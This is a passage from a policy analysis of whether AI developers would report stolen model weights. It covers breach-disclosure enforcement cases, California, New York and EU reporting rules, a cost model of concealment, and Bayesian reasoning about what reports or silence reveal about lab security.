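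Uber itself avoided prosecution. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2022), the company paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, about $2.60 for each affected user. It also had to accept outside assessments of its security. Prosecutors had also charged Sullivan with wire fraud for failing to notify the drivers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Former Uber CSO Faces New Charge for 2016 Breach*), but a judge dismissed those charges before trial, according to ASIS International.

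The case should frighten any security chief tempted to mislead an investigator. The FTC is now investigating the AI industry, and if it asks a developer to list its intrusions, an executive who deliberately leaves one out will be in much the same position as Sullivan. But the obstruction law he broke covers only federal proceedings, so hiding a breach from California's Attorney General would be illegal only if another law prohibited it. The conviction also gives a developer little reason to volunteer a theft that no agency has asked about.

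Concealment can also hurt other companies. After Uber paid the hackers, they broke into Lynda.com, an online education company, and tried to extort money from it too.

### Misleading investors

Yahoo's security team learned within days of a December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen the account details of hundreds of millions of users, data the team called the company's "crown jewels". Senior managers and lawyers knew about the breach, but Yahoo did not tell its auditors or outside counsel. According to the SEC (2018), it kept telling investors that breaches were a risk without mentioning that a huge one had already happened. Yahoo disclosed the breach in 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon.

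In April 2018 Yahoo agreed to pay the SEC $35 million without admitting or denying the findings. Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in* describes this as the agency's first enforcement action against a public company over breach disclosure. Yahoo had already agreed to pay shareholders $80 million. Shareholders also sued Google's parent, Alphabet, for allegedly concealing a flaw that had exposed users' private data. The Supreme Court let that suit proceed in 2022 (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit*), and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

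The SEC said in the Yahoo case that "[w]e do not second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure. That approach protects a company that investigates a breach properly and honestly decides it isn't material. It could also protect a developer that seriously underestimates what a foreign intelligence service might do with its model weights.

#### The SolarWinds cases

In December 2020 SolarWinds, which makes network management software, disclosed that hackers had compromised its Orion product. The hackers, who worked for Russia, had used it to get into other organisations. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over what they had told investors about how the hack had affected them. The Record's *Four cyber companies fined for SolarWinds disclosure failures* lists the penalties, and PYMNTS summarises the allegations.

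| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyber risks as hypothetical after intruders had got in |
| Avaya | $1 million | Said the intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described the risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Didn't disclose the extent of the attack |

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC charged Check Point and Unisys because they kept using language much like what they had used before the breach. It charged Avaya and Mimecast because they admitted a breach but left out details that the SEC thought investors would want. The charges required only negligence, not an intent to deceive.

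Anthropic now has public shareholders. If it discovered a serious theft of model weights and repeated its prospectus's general warnings unchanged in its next annual report, it would be doing roughly what the SEC accused Unisys of doing. OpenAI isn't listed, but securities fraud rules also cover shares that private companies sell to investors.

Still, enforcement is rare. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Files Actions Against 4 Public Companies for Negligent Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024) reports that the four settlements doubled the SEC's total of such cases, which implies a new total of about eight. Two SEC commissioners dissented, complaining that their colleagues had relied on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*.

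The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself could have mattered most for AI developers. The agency sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It had never sued a security executive over a cybersecurity issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*. In July 2024 a judge dismissed much of the case but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. Developers' safety frameworks contain similar descriptions of security controls, so a verdict would have helped show how a court would judge them.

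The SolarWinds case ended without a verdict. The two sides reported a settlement in principle in July 2025, but the SEC permanently dropped the case on 20 November. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the dismissal didn't address what might have changed.

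Security executives probably have less to fear from the SEC now than they did in 2023, which may make them more willing to document weaknesses. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had worried security chiefs would stop documenting them if the SEC could use the documents against them. Without those records, companies would find weaknesses harder to fix and investigators would have less evidence after a breach.

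### Consumer law and the AI laws

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers about their security. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can negotiate a binding order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. After learning of Uber's second breach, the FTC withdrew its acceptance of its original agreement with the company and prepared one with more reporting duties. States can sue under their own consumer laws, as California is doing against OpenAI.

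SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is better suited to AI developers. Suppose a large developer knew that a thief had defeated its controls but kept publishing a claim like OpenAI's, that independent assessments validate the controls' effectiveness. California's Attorney General could argue that the claim had become misleading, whether or not the theft was reportable. The EU's fines for false answers to the Commission can be far larger than SB 53's penalties.

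### What would silence cost a lab?

Suppose that in 2027 a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue learns that somebody has used its stolen weights to seriously injure people. This is Case D, the only test case that clearly requires a report in California, New York and the EU. The company can report the incident and announce it, report it confidentially, or stay silent. The example rests on three assumptions:

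- The company loses $1 billion in business if the public finds out, however that happens.
- A confidential report has a 10 percent chance of leaking.
- If anyone discovers that the company stayed silent, it pays the maximum for one violation in each place: $1 million in California, $1 million in New York and $600 million (3 percent of its revenue) in the EU.

With a 20 percent chance of discovery, staying silent costs the company an average of 0.2 × $1,602 million, or about $320 million. Confidential reporting costs an average of $280 million, even though the risk of a leak raises the chance that the public finds out from 20 to 28 percent. The table gives the average cost for other chances of discovery, in millions of dollars.

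| Chance of discovery | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and announce | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Report confidentially | 145 | 280 | 550 | 910 |
| Stay silent, all three penalties | 80 | 320 | 801 | 1,442 |
| Stay silent, American penalties only | 50 | 200 | 501 | 902 |

The American penalties barely affect whether concealing a breach is cheaper than reporting it confidentially. Without the EU fine, concealment is cheaper even if the chance of discovery is 90 percent. Once the fine is included, concealment is cheaper only if that chance is below about 14 percent.

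The result therefore depends mainly on the chance of discovery. Doubling the commercial loss raises the break-even chance of discovery from 14 to 25 percent, and halving the loss lowers it to 8 percent. The real chance varies far more, from almost zero when a foreign intelligence service silently copies the weights to almost certain when someone posts them online.

Two of the assumptions may be wrong. The Commission might impose much less than the maximum fine, and if it imposed a tenth, the break-even point would rise to 62 percent. But customers might punish a cover-up more than a breach. If concealment doubled the commercial loss, confidential reporting would become cheaper above about 9 percent, even with the American penalties alone. Potential damage to its reputation would therefore give a company a much stronger reason to report than California's fine.

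The calculation is different for a listed company, because it must announce a material incident and so has no lawful way to keep the matter confidential. Even if it also expected to pay the $115 million that Yahoo paid in total, silence would cost less on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded 58 percent. (Shareholders of a company as valuable as Anthropic could claim far more than Yahoo's did.)

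In Case A, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and nobody gets hurt. The American penalties for not reporting don't apply, and the EU fine is doubtful. If there were no fines and a cover-up did no extra commercial harm, concealing the theft would cost the company the least, however likely discovery was.

All of these figures are calculated as if the company were a single decision-maker, but executives, unlike companies, can go to prison. A security chief might refuse to mislead the FTC even if doing so would save the company $1 billion, because he would risk a conviction himself and get none of the savings.

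### Insiders and their protection

When a theft leaves no trace outside the company, outsiders will probably learn of it only if an insider tells them. Uber's new managers exposed the 2016 breach, and two anonymous sources told the New York Times about the breach of OpenAI's staff forum. Concealing a breach usually requires help, since somebody has to investigate the intrusion, fix the weakness and pay any ransom.

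SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the broader definition of an incident that applies to whistleblowers, someone whose job is to guard the weights should qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice a strange download probably would not.

Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against covered employees, or use contracts to silence them, for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employees must reasonably believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law doesn't protect disclosures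 to journalists, so it would not have covered the Times's sources. Covered employees' reports, like developers' reports, are exempt from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened the safeguards. An early draft of the law also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who helped manage risks from AI models. Leaving out contractors is a serious gap. When a few contractors misused Anthropic's models, for example, their colleagues would have been well placed to report it.

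The law protects a security manager who tells the Attorney General that the company has broken its own framework, so "illusion" is too strong a word for whistleblower protection in that case. It is closer to the truth for an ordinary engineer who knows about a theft the company hasn't disclosed. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects those who report violations of law, and concealing the theft may not be one.

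Insiders at a listed developer can also report a concealed breach to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Whistleblowers don't have to be employees. On a penalty the size of Yahoo's, the award would be between $3.5 million and $10.5 million.

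## What share of breaches do reporting laws bring to light?

Nobody knows what share of intrusions at AI developers becomes public, because the reporting laws are too new and there is no independent count of intrusions to compare with the reports. Other industries have longer records, but these aren't encouraging. Of the attacks on American listed companies that became known between 2010 and 2015, outsiders discovered about half before the company disclosed them. In the cases that one large security firm investigated in 2025, about half of the victims had learned of the intrusion from someone else. Neither figure includes intrusions that never came to light, so the true record is probably worse. It may be worse still for stolen model weights, because the thief doesn't need to do anything the victim would notice.

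### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Researchers can't count breaches that are still secret, but they can study the ones that companies failed to keep secret. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks*, combined two databases to get 276 attacks on 156 American listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They sorted the attacks into three groups:

- In 143 cases (52 percent), the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
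- In 47 cases (17 percent), the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider discovered it.
- In 86 cases (31 percent), an outsider discovered the attack and the company said it was immaterial or ignored the news.

The withheld attacks seem to have been worse than the disclosed ones. Share prices fell by an average of 3.56 percent, relative to the market, in the month after an outsider exposed a withheld attack, but by only 0.72 percent after a company's own disclosure. The authors concluded that managers tend to disclose small attacks and withhold large ones.

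They also used these two numbers to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a manager will disclose. If investors think a silent company is hiding an attack with probability *p*, and that hidden attacks cost *L* on average, they will already have marked down its shares by *p* × *L*. A manager who wants a high share price will therefore disclose an attack that costs less than this, because the news is better than investors feared, and hide one that costs more.

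The paper uses the 3.56 percent for *L*. The cut-off couldn't be observed directly, so the paper assumes that the losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the cut-off. That makes the cut-off twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44 percent, and *p* is then 1.44 / 3.56, or about 40 percent.

The 40 percent figure means that managers tend to stay silent about an attack unless investors already see about a 40 percent chance that one has happened, not that companies hide 40 percent of attacks. If a spy quietly copied a lab's weights, outsiders would usually have no particular reason to suspect it, so on this model the lab's managers would keep the theft to themselves.

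The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on doubling the 0.72 percent fall, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the 3.56 percent fall may also reflect investors punishing the company for its silence, although the paper tries to separate this from the damage of the attack itself. The biggest weakness is that the sample contains only attacks that somebody eventually revealed.

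The sample also contains few attacks that resemble a theft of weights. In 206 of the 276 cases, the intruders accessed confidential records such as card numbers, passwords or medical files, whose owners may notice their misuse. At most 58 involved stolen intellectual property, and that number includes attacks that interrupted a company's services.

Companies that disclosed attacks had an average of 14 stock analysts following them, compared with 10 for companies that withheld attacks, and 22 percent of them were in high-tech industries, compared with 9 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, resembles the disclosing companies in both respects. OpenAI would not have qualified for the sample because it isn't listed. The paper suggests that high-tech companies may disclose more because they fear lawsuits, but acknowledges that these companies may instead detect attacks faster.

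One of the two databases contains thousands of breaches that security companies and other organisations recorded, mostly without naming the victim. Amir and colleagues suspected that many of the unnamed victims were listed companies that did not want investors to know. They also compared the roughly 300 attacks that listed companies disclosed in those years with Verizon's estimate of more than 20,000 breaches across the American private sector. A disclosure rate can't be calculated from those figures, because most private businesses aren't listed and didn't have to disclose breaches to investors.

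### The SEC rule since 2023

All of these attacks happened before December 2023, when the SEC's Item 1.05 began requiring listed companies to announce material incidents. Disclosures rose at first. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures from 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024, and found a 60 percent increase in disclosed incidents after the rule took effect (IT Brew, 2025).

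Some of the increase came from companies announcing incidents that the rule didn't cover. According to Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2025), companies said in many early filings under Item 1.05 that the incident had not had a material impact. In May 2024 the SEC clarified that companies should use a different item for voluntary announcements. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 41 companies had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 of them voluntarily and 15 under Item 1.05.

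The mandatory filings remain rare. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, found 54 from 36 companies by 12 November 2025, almost two years after the rule took effect. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) called the first year's total far lower than might be expected given the growing risk of attacks, and said the filings gave few details. But the low count doesn't prove that companies are breaking the rule, because most attacks may not be material, and nobody outside the companies knows how many are.

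Block mainly studied share prices, which fell by an average of 3.07 percent from the day before a filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 percent, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43 percent. The study is small, doesn't adjust for wider market movements, and treats repeat filings by one company as separate incidents, though some may be updates on the same one. If the pattern holds, a company as large as Alphabet has less to fear from an honest filing than its executives might think. However, none of these filings is known to have reported the theft of a frontier model, and investors might react much more negatively to that.

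A disclosure law can also miss most attacks because it doesn't apply to most victims. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures* (Adams and Moore, 2025) examines what companies wrote in their annual reports before and after a ransomware attack. It starts from a university database of 946 ransomware incidents between 2018 and 2021. Removing duplicates, private companies, non-profits and foreign firms left 61 American listed companies, or about one for every 15 incidents. Even if all 61 had disclosed everything, investors would have learned about only a small minority of the attacks. The database covers only ransomware, so it can't show what share of quieter intrusions such a law would reach.

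European law doesn't provide a better estimate, because authorities don't normally publish the reports they receive under the GDPR or NIS2, and researchers can't compare them with a list of known breaches.

Clear duties to disclose seem to affect how managers behave. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required disclosure than when the law left more to their discretion. The SEC's materiality test gives managers a good deal of discretion.

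### Intrusions that companies don't notice

A company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The most recent large set of figures on detection comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the attacks that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences.

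The table shows how the victims found out.

| Who first alerted the victim | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

These cases come from one vendor and are not a random sample. Companies tend to hire Mandiant when an intrusion is serious and they can afford the help, and the firm sells services that detect intruders. More importantly, the figures include only intrusions that were eventually detected. They leave out an intruder who got in five years ago and is still there undetected, so the real median for espionage must be longer than 122 days if many spies are never caught.

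Late detection also makes it harder to find out what happened. Mandiant reports that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives intruders continued access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, so by the time they notice such an intrusion, they can no longer see how the intruder got in. Some intruders also delete the logs. A lab in this position might know that someone had reached the systems storing its weights but not whether they had copied the weights. By contrast, Google's records still showed uploads by its engineer Linwei Ding 19 months after he began making them.

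### Why a theft of weights is harder to notice

Ransomware gangs need their victims to know about the attack so that they can collect a ransom. In almost half of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the gang. A foreign intelligence service that has copied a lab's weights (Case A) has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, so the lab can't expect the attacker to alert it.

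Thefts of personal data are often discovered later, when criminals try to profit from the data. In 2014 hackers used a supplier's login to enter the network of Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, and took 56 million card numbers. They went unnoticed for months. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) says the company apparently learned of the breach only when the journalist Brian Krebs reported it. Card thefts can be discovered this way because banks and customers see the fraudulent payments. A thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines leaves no such evidence.

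Outsiders sometimes warn a lab about an intrusion, as they did when contractors misused Anthropic's models. But those contractors were using Anthropic's own servers, and people outside the company knew about the misuse. Outsiders would be much less likely to warn a lab if a spy agency were running a stolen copy of a model in its own data centre.

Weights are harder to move unnoticed than card numbers because the files are larger. The big labs also probably have better security teams than the average company in Mandiant's caseload. But the people most likely to want the weights are also more skilled than the average intruder, and they only have to succeed once. They can leave after copying the files, and the lab can then discover the theft only if it searches its old records or someone reveals it.

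### Do disclosure laws improve security?

Lawmakers hope that companies will guard their data better if they know they will have to admit to losing it. The best-known test of breach laws, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), measured their effect on identity theft instead. Because American states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare states with and without them. They used identity theft reports to the FTC from each state for each half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The chief weakness is that the data came from victims, and many victims never report the crime or know how the thief got their details.

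*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* (Kesari 2024) extended the data to 2020 and examined individual provisions. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reported identity theft by about 5.6 percent, close to the earlier estimate. A duty to notify a state regulator reduced it by 9.6 percent. The regulator result is mildly encouraging for AI laws that send reports to officials. However, breach laws also notify the people affected, and the study's method couldn't show why telling a regulator helped.

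Kesari also found that identity theft reports rose by about 4.9 percent where companies had to disclose breaches even after concluding that the risk to consumers was low. Even if it shows that broad reporting duties can backfire, this finding is weak support for the injury condition in California and New York, which excludes every theft until somebody is hurt, not only low-risk breaches. The theft of a frontier model is not low-risk. The result is also uncertain. Kesari acknowledges that an earlier study by the Kansas City Fed (2016) found the opposite about low-risk exemptions, and he warns that his own data cover few years before the first laws and only the crimes that people reported.

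Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* (2023) measures breaches directly, comparing states before and after they passed laws between 2003 and 2018. It finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no decrease in the misuse of data over the longer term. But the laws also affect how many breaches are counted. Romanosky and colleagues had already warned that reported breaches rise after a law passes because companies have to disclose more of them. If actual breaches fell at the same time, the two changes could cancel out and the count would show no effect.

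Companies may fail to improve their security because customers don't punish them for breaches. Hydari and colleagues tested this with debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the company's 2014 breach announcement. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 stores that didn't, reasoning that angry customers would switch where switching was easy. They found no sign of a decline in sales.

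That result is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a loss of 15 percent. The evidence on visits is more convincing, since the data rule out a fall of more than about 5 percent. The study also covers only one retailer and payments through one bank, and it would miss customers who left Home Depot for anywhere other than a nearby Lowe's. An AI developer could lose more customers than Home Depot did, because a business that uses Claude or ChatGPT may be able to change suppliers more easily than someone who needs timber the same day.

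The measured benefits of breach laws may not carry over to AI developers. Kesari attributes the largest effects to provisions that help consumers limit the damage, for example by closing an account or freezing their credit, and suggests that trying to punish companies by harming their reputations may be counterproductive. If a thief has a copy of a model's weights, neither the public nor the developer can cancel it like a stolen card. So a reporting law for weights would have to work mainly by making labs more careful beforehand, and these studies provide little evidence that breach laws have that effect.

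## What does a report, or silence, prove?

As long as California and New York require a report only after somebody has been hurt, a year without reports is almost no evidence that a lab is secure. A report is stronger evidence, but it can count for or against the lab, because a lab has to notice an intrusion to report it. The details in a report can matter more than the filing itself, since they can show that something the lab said about its security was false.

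### The calculation

The chance of a report in a given year is the product of the chances of the steps that lead to it:

P(report) = P(intrusion) × P(detected) × P(reportable) × P(filed)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so P(detected) is the share of intrusions that the lab notices. P(intrusion) is the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, similar to the "incident rate" in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), which is the share of computers that attackers get into at least once during a given period. For simplicity, we assume that a lab suffers at most one intrusion a year and either detects it that year or never does.

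Suppose an outsider knows that a lab is either strong or weak, and thinks the two equally likely. The figures below are invented.

| | Strong lab | Weak lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intrusion in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Share of intrusions it detects | 70% | 30% |
| Share of detected, reportable intrusions it files | 90% | 90% |

Suppose also that 2 percent of intrusions are reportable. That is a guess at what an injury condition might leave. The strong lab then has a 0.063 percent chance of filing a report in a year (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.9), and the weak lab has a 0.216 percent chance. Both will almost certainly stay silent, so silence hardly distinguishes them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a silent lab is weak. With even starting odds, it is the weak lab's chance of silence divided by the sum of both labs' chances:

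0.99784 / (0.99784 + 0.99937) = 49.96 percent

At that rate, the outsider would need about 265 silent years to lower the figure from its initial 50 percent to 40 percent. Silence is equally weak evidence about whether anyone broke in. It lowers the chance that this lab had an intrusion during the year from 22.5 percent to 22.4 percent.

The table gives the result for other evidence and other assumptions.

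| What the outsider learns | Chance that the lab is weak |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One silent year, 2% of intrusions reportable | 49.96% |
| One silent year, all intrusions reportable | About 48% |
| Five silent years, all intrusions reportable | About 40% |
| One report | About 77% |
| One report, if a weak lab detects only 5% of its intrusions | About 36% |

Making every intrusion reportable would help only somewhat, because the weak lab would still fail to detect 70 percent of its intrusions. If both labs also detected and filed everything, five years without a report would lower the chance that the lab is weak to about 9 percent. So most of what we could learn from silence under a broad reporting law depends on how well the labs monitor themselves, which the law doesn't control.

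A report moves the estimate much further, to 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.0315), or about 77 percent. This figure doesn't depend on whether 2 percent or all of the intrusions are reportable, because the reportable share is the same for both labs and cancels out. An injury condition therefore makes reports very rare but no less informative.

The result also depends on the outsider's initial estimate. An outsider who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the lab was weak would raise that to about 46 percent after a report, and could still reasonably think the lab was probably strong. A second report in another year would raise the 77 percent to about 92 percent, provided that the two intrusions had unrelated causes. If the same unfixed flaw let both intruders in, the second report would be stronger evidence about the lab's repairs than about its defences in general.

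### When a report favours the lab that files it

In the last row of the table, the weak lab detects only 5 percent of its intrusions. Its chance of filing a report in a year falls to 1.8 percent, while the strong lab's stays at 3.15 percent (with all intrusions reportable). Contrary to the usual conclusion, a report is then more likely to have come from the strong lab, even though the weak lab suffers eight times as many intrusions.

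The reversal happens whenever the strong lab's advantage in detecting intrusions is larger than its advantage in preventing them. With these figures, the strong lab must be more than eight times as likely to detect an intrusion, so the weak lab must detect fewer than about 9 percent of its intrusions. One silent year then raises the chance that a lab is weak, but only from 50 to 50.3 percent.

Concealment has the same effect as bad monitoring. If the weak lab detected 30 percent of its intrusions but filed only a quarter of the required reports, a report would again be more likely to come from the strong lab.

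An eightfold gap in detection is extreme for some intrusions. When weights appear online (Case C), even the worst-run lab finds out, so detection is about equal across labs, and a report would raise the chance that the lab is weak to about 89 percent. Monitoring matters most when a spy copies the weights and says nothing (Case A). A lab that catches such a spy may well deserve more trust than rivals that have reported nothing, although the theft itself is worse news than almost any other.

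Incident counts from other organisations have the same problem. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) warns that these counts depend on how mature an organisation's reporting is, how much of its activity it logs, and how serious an event must be before staff escalate it. In this small study, organisations measured their security and then fixed the gaps they found. Finance organisations had the best logging at the start and the smallest fall in incidents, 4 to 9 percent, perhaps because they had less room to improve. But the paper also attributes part of the fall across the study to changes in how organisations detected and recorded incidents, and these changes affected the finance group less. Even a single lab's count can therefore change from one year to the next without any change in its security.

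The paper recommends that labs separately record events that staff detected but did not escalate. A lab that did this would have a larger and more embarrassing total than one that didn't, which may partly explain why OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control looks so bad.

Readers learn even less from anonymous counts. Suppose California's office covers five labs, each equally likely to be strong or weak, and publishes a summary showing one incident in a year. The chance that any particular lab is weak rises from 50 to about 55 percent. Because readers can't tell which lab filed the report, that increase applies equally to the four that filed nothing. California's first summary may have this problem.

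### What a useful report would state

Four facts would tell an outsider much more than the existence of a report:

- **Entry point.** How the intruder got in shows how much skill the theft took. A guessed password is more damning than a flaw that nobody knew about.
- **Dwell time.** The time between entry and detection shows how well the lab was watching, and how long the intruder had to copy files.
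- **Who detected it.** The lab's own monitoring may have caught the intruder, or somebody outside may have had to tell the lab.
- **Which promised control failed.** This connects the intrusion to what the lab had told the public.

Who detected an intrusion reveals a surprising amount about a lab's security. Suppose the strong lab's own monitoring catches 70 percent of its intrusions, the weak lab's catches 5 percent, and outsiders alert either lab to a fifth of the intrusions it misses. A report that doesn't mention who found the intruder raises the chance that the lab is weak to about 72 percent. If the report also states who found him, the chance is about 36 percent when it was the lab's own monitoring and about 96 percent when an outsider had to tell the lab.

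These numbers are also invented, and a lab would have an obvious reason to credit its own staff. But an outsider who raised the alarm can contradict a false answer, as Hugging Face could have if OpenAI had said it noticed the July attack first.

The next table compares the four facts with what the law requires. Developers and the public can already file reports in California through the portal linked in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The EU columns follow the Code of Practice text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

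| Fact | California and New York | EU initial report | EU final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Not required | Probably, in the chain of events | Probably |
| Dwell time | Only the date of the incident | Start and end dates, but no date of detection | Same |
| Who detected it | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Which promised control failed | Not required | Not required | Probably |

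The date on the American forms is ambiguous when stolen weights lead to an injury months later, because the incident includes both the theft and the injury. A lab could give the date of the injury and omit the date of the theft. Amending a report is optional in both New York and California, according to IRMI, a risk management publisher.

The EU requires more, though the Code seems to have been written with misbehaving models in mind rather than thieves. In the final report's analysis of root causes, the Code lists failed protections only among the factors that contributed to "the model's outputs". When a person copies a file, there may be no outputs to describe, so a lab might argue that this item doesn't require it to discuss its failed protections. The argument is weak, because the Code says the analysis should inform the risk assessment. Even if it succeeded, the lab would still have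 to describe the chain of events, which would be hard to do honestly without saying how the thief got in.

A lab doesn't have to report when it discovered the theft, but the AI Office can often estimate the date. If the five-day deadline applies and the lab meets it, the lab became aware of the incident at most five days before filing. If the lab also knows when the thief got in, the AI Office can subtract that date from the estimated discovery date to get an approximate dwell time.

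A lab doesn't have to tell the AI Office who detected the intrusion. The Commission's template follows the Code, so it probably doesn't require this either. Unless a careful official asks, the AI Office will find out only if the lab chooses to include it in the chain of events.

### When a breach contradicts a claim

The calculation yields only probabilities, and no number of years without a report would rule out that a lab is weak. Herley (2016) argues more generally, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, that no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure, although a break-in shows that a system is insecure. The next attack could therefore always refute a claim that certain defences are sufficient.

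In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley explained that nobody can ever show that a measure is not necessary for security. After a breach, a lab usually announces extra protections. If no further breach follows, the lab can credit the new protections, and outsiders can't show that they made no difference.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop like scientific theories in Karl Popper's philosophy, with each counterexample forcing a revision. After a breach, a lab could improve its defences or narrow its claim so that the breach no longer contradicts it. Only the first makes the weights safer, and an outsider would have to compare the old and new versions of the lab's safety framework to tell which the lab had done.

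A claim also has to be specific enough that a counterexample could exist. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, which describes a method for arguing that software is trustworthy, defines a claim as a statement whose truth someone can evaluate, and recommends splitting large claims into smaller ones. "We protect our weights" could become separate claims that the lab encrypts every stored copy, records where each copy is, and receives an alert when someone moves one. Outsiders can learn very little about the large claim from a theft, but the details might show that one of the smaller claims was false.

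A breach refutes a claim if the claim was in force at the time, covered the system the intruder reached, and ruled out something that happened. If the claim is limited to certain attackers, the evidence must also show that such an attacker could have succeeded. The table applies these conditions to several developer claims and to one measure from the EU Code.

| Claim | A finding that would contradict it |
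|---|---|
| OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights at rest | The thief copied an unencrypted file from storage |
| Independent assessments "validate effectiveness" at OpenAI | No assessor had tested the control that failed, or one had reported that it didn't work |
| Anthropic is well protected against "most attackers" | The theft needed only skills that most attackers have |
| Google DeepMind uses "state-of-the-art" protections | Rivals already used a control that would have stopped the thief |
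| EU Code: check who may access the weights at least every six months | The thief used an account that nobody had checked for a year |

The entry from the EU Code is the easiest to test. An unchecked account breaks the promise, no matter who the thief was, how many others had failed, or whether he copied anything. The Code has similar measures, including alerts when somebody copies the weights to an unmanaged device and a registry of every device that stores them. If investigators found that a stolen copy came from a server missing from the registry, the lab couldn't plausibly claim to have kept a complete one. A signatory may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its confidential Model Report.

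The objectives themselves are harder to use. The Code sets them in order to meet the lab's Security Goal, its statement of which attackers its defences should stop, so a theft by any other attacker probably doesn't break the promise. But one objective is the "prevention of unauthorised copying of model parameters to unmanaged devices", and read literally, any such theft would mean the lab had failed to achieve it, even if a foreign intelligence service had spent years on the theft.

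A false claim isn't necessarily illegal. California's ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a lab that didn't know its alerts had stopped working could have described them inaccurately without breaking the ban. Outsiders would still have learned that the description was wrong.

### Does one breach refute "reasonable" security?

A lab that promised only reasonable security can rightly object that such security sometimes fails, so the public would often be wrong to treat a breach alone as proof of negligence. The strong lab in the calculation has a 5 percent chance of an intrusion each year, or about 40 percent over ten years. If all five of California's imaginary labs were strong, the chance that at least one of them suffered an intrusion in any given year would still be 23 percent.

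Legally, too, a theft does not prove that a company failed to take reasonable security measures. The jury in Linwei Ding's case accepted that Google had taken such measures to protect some of its secrets, even though he had copied files for almost a year.

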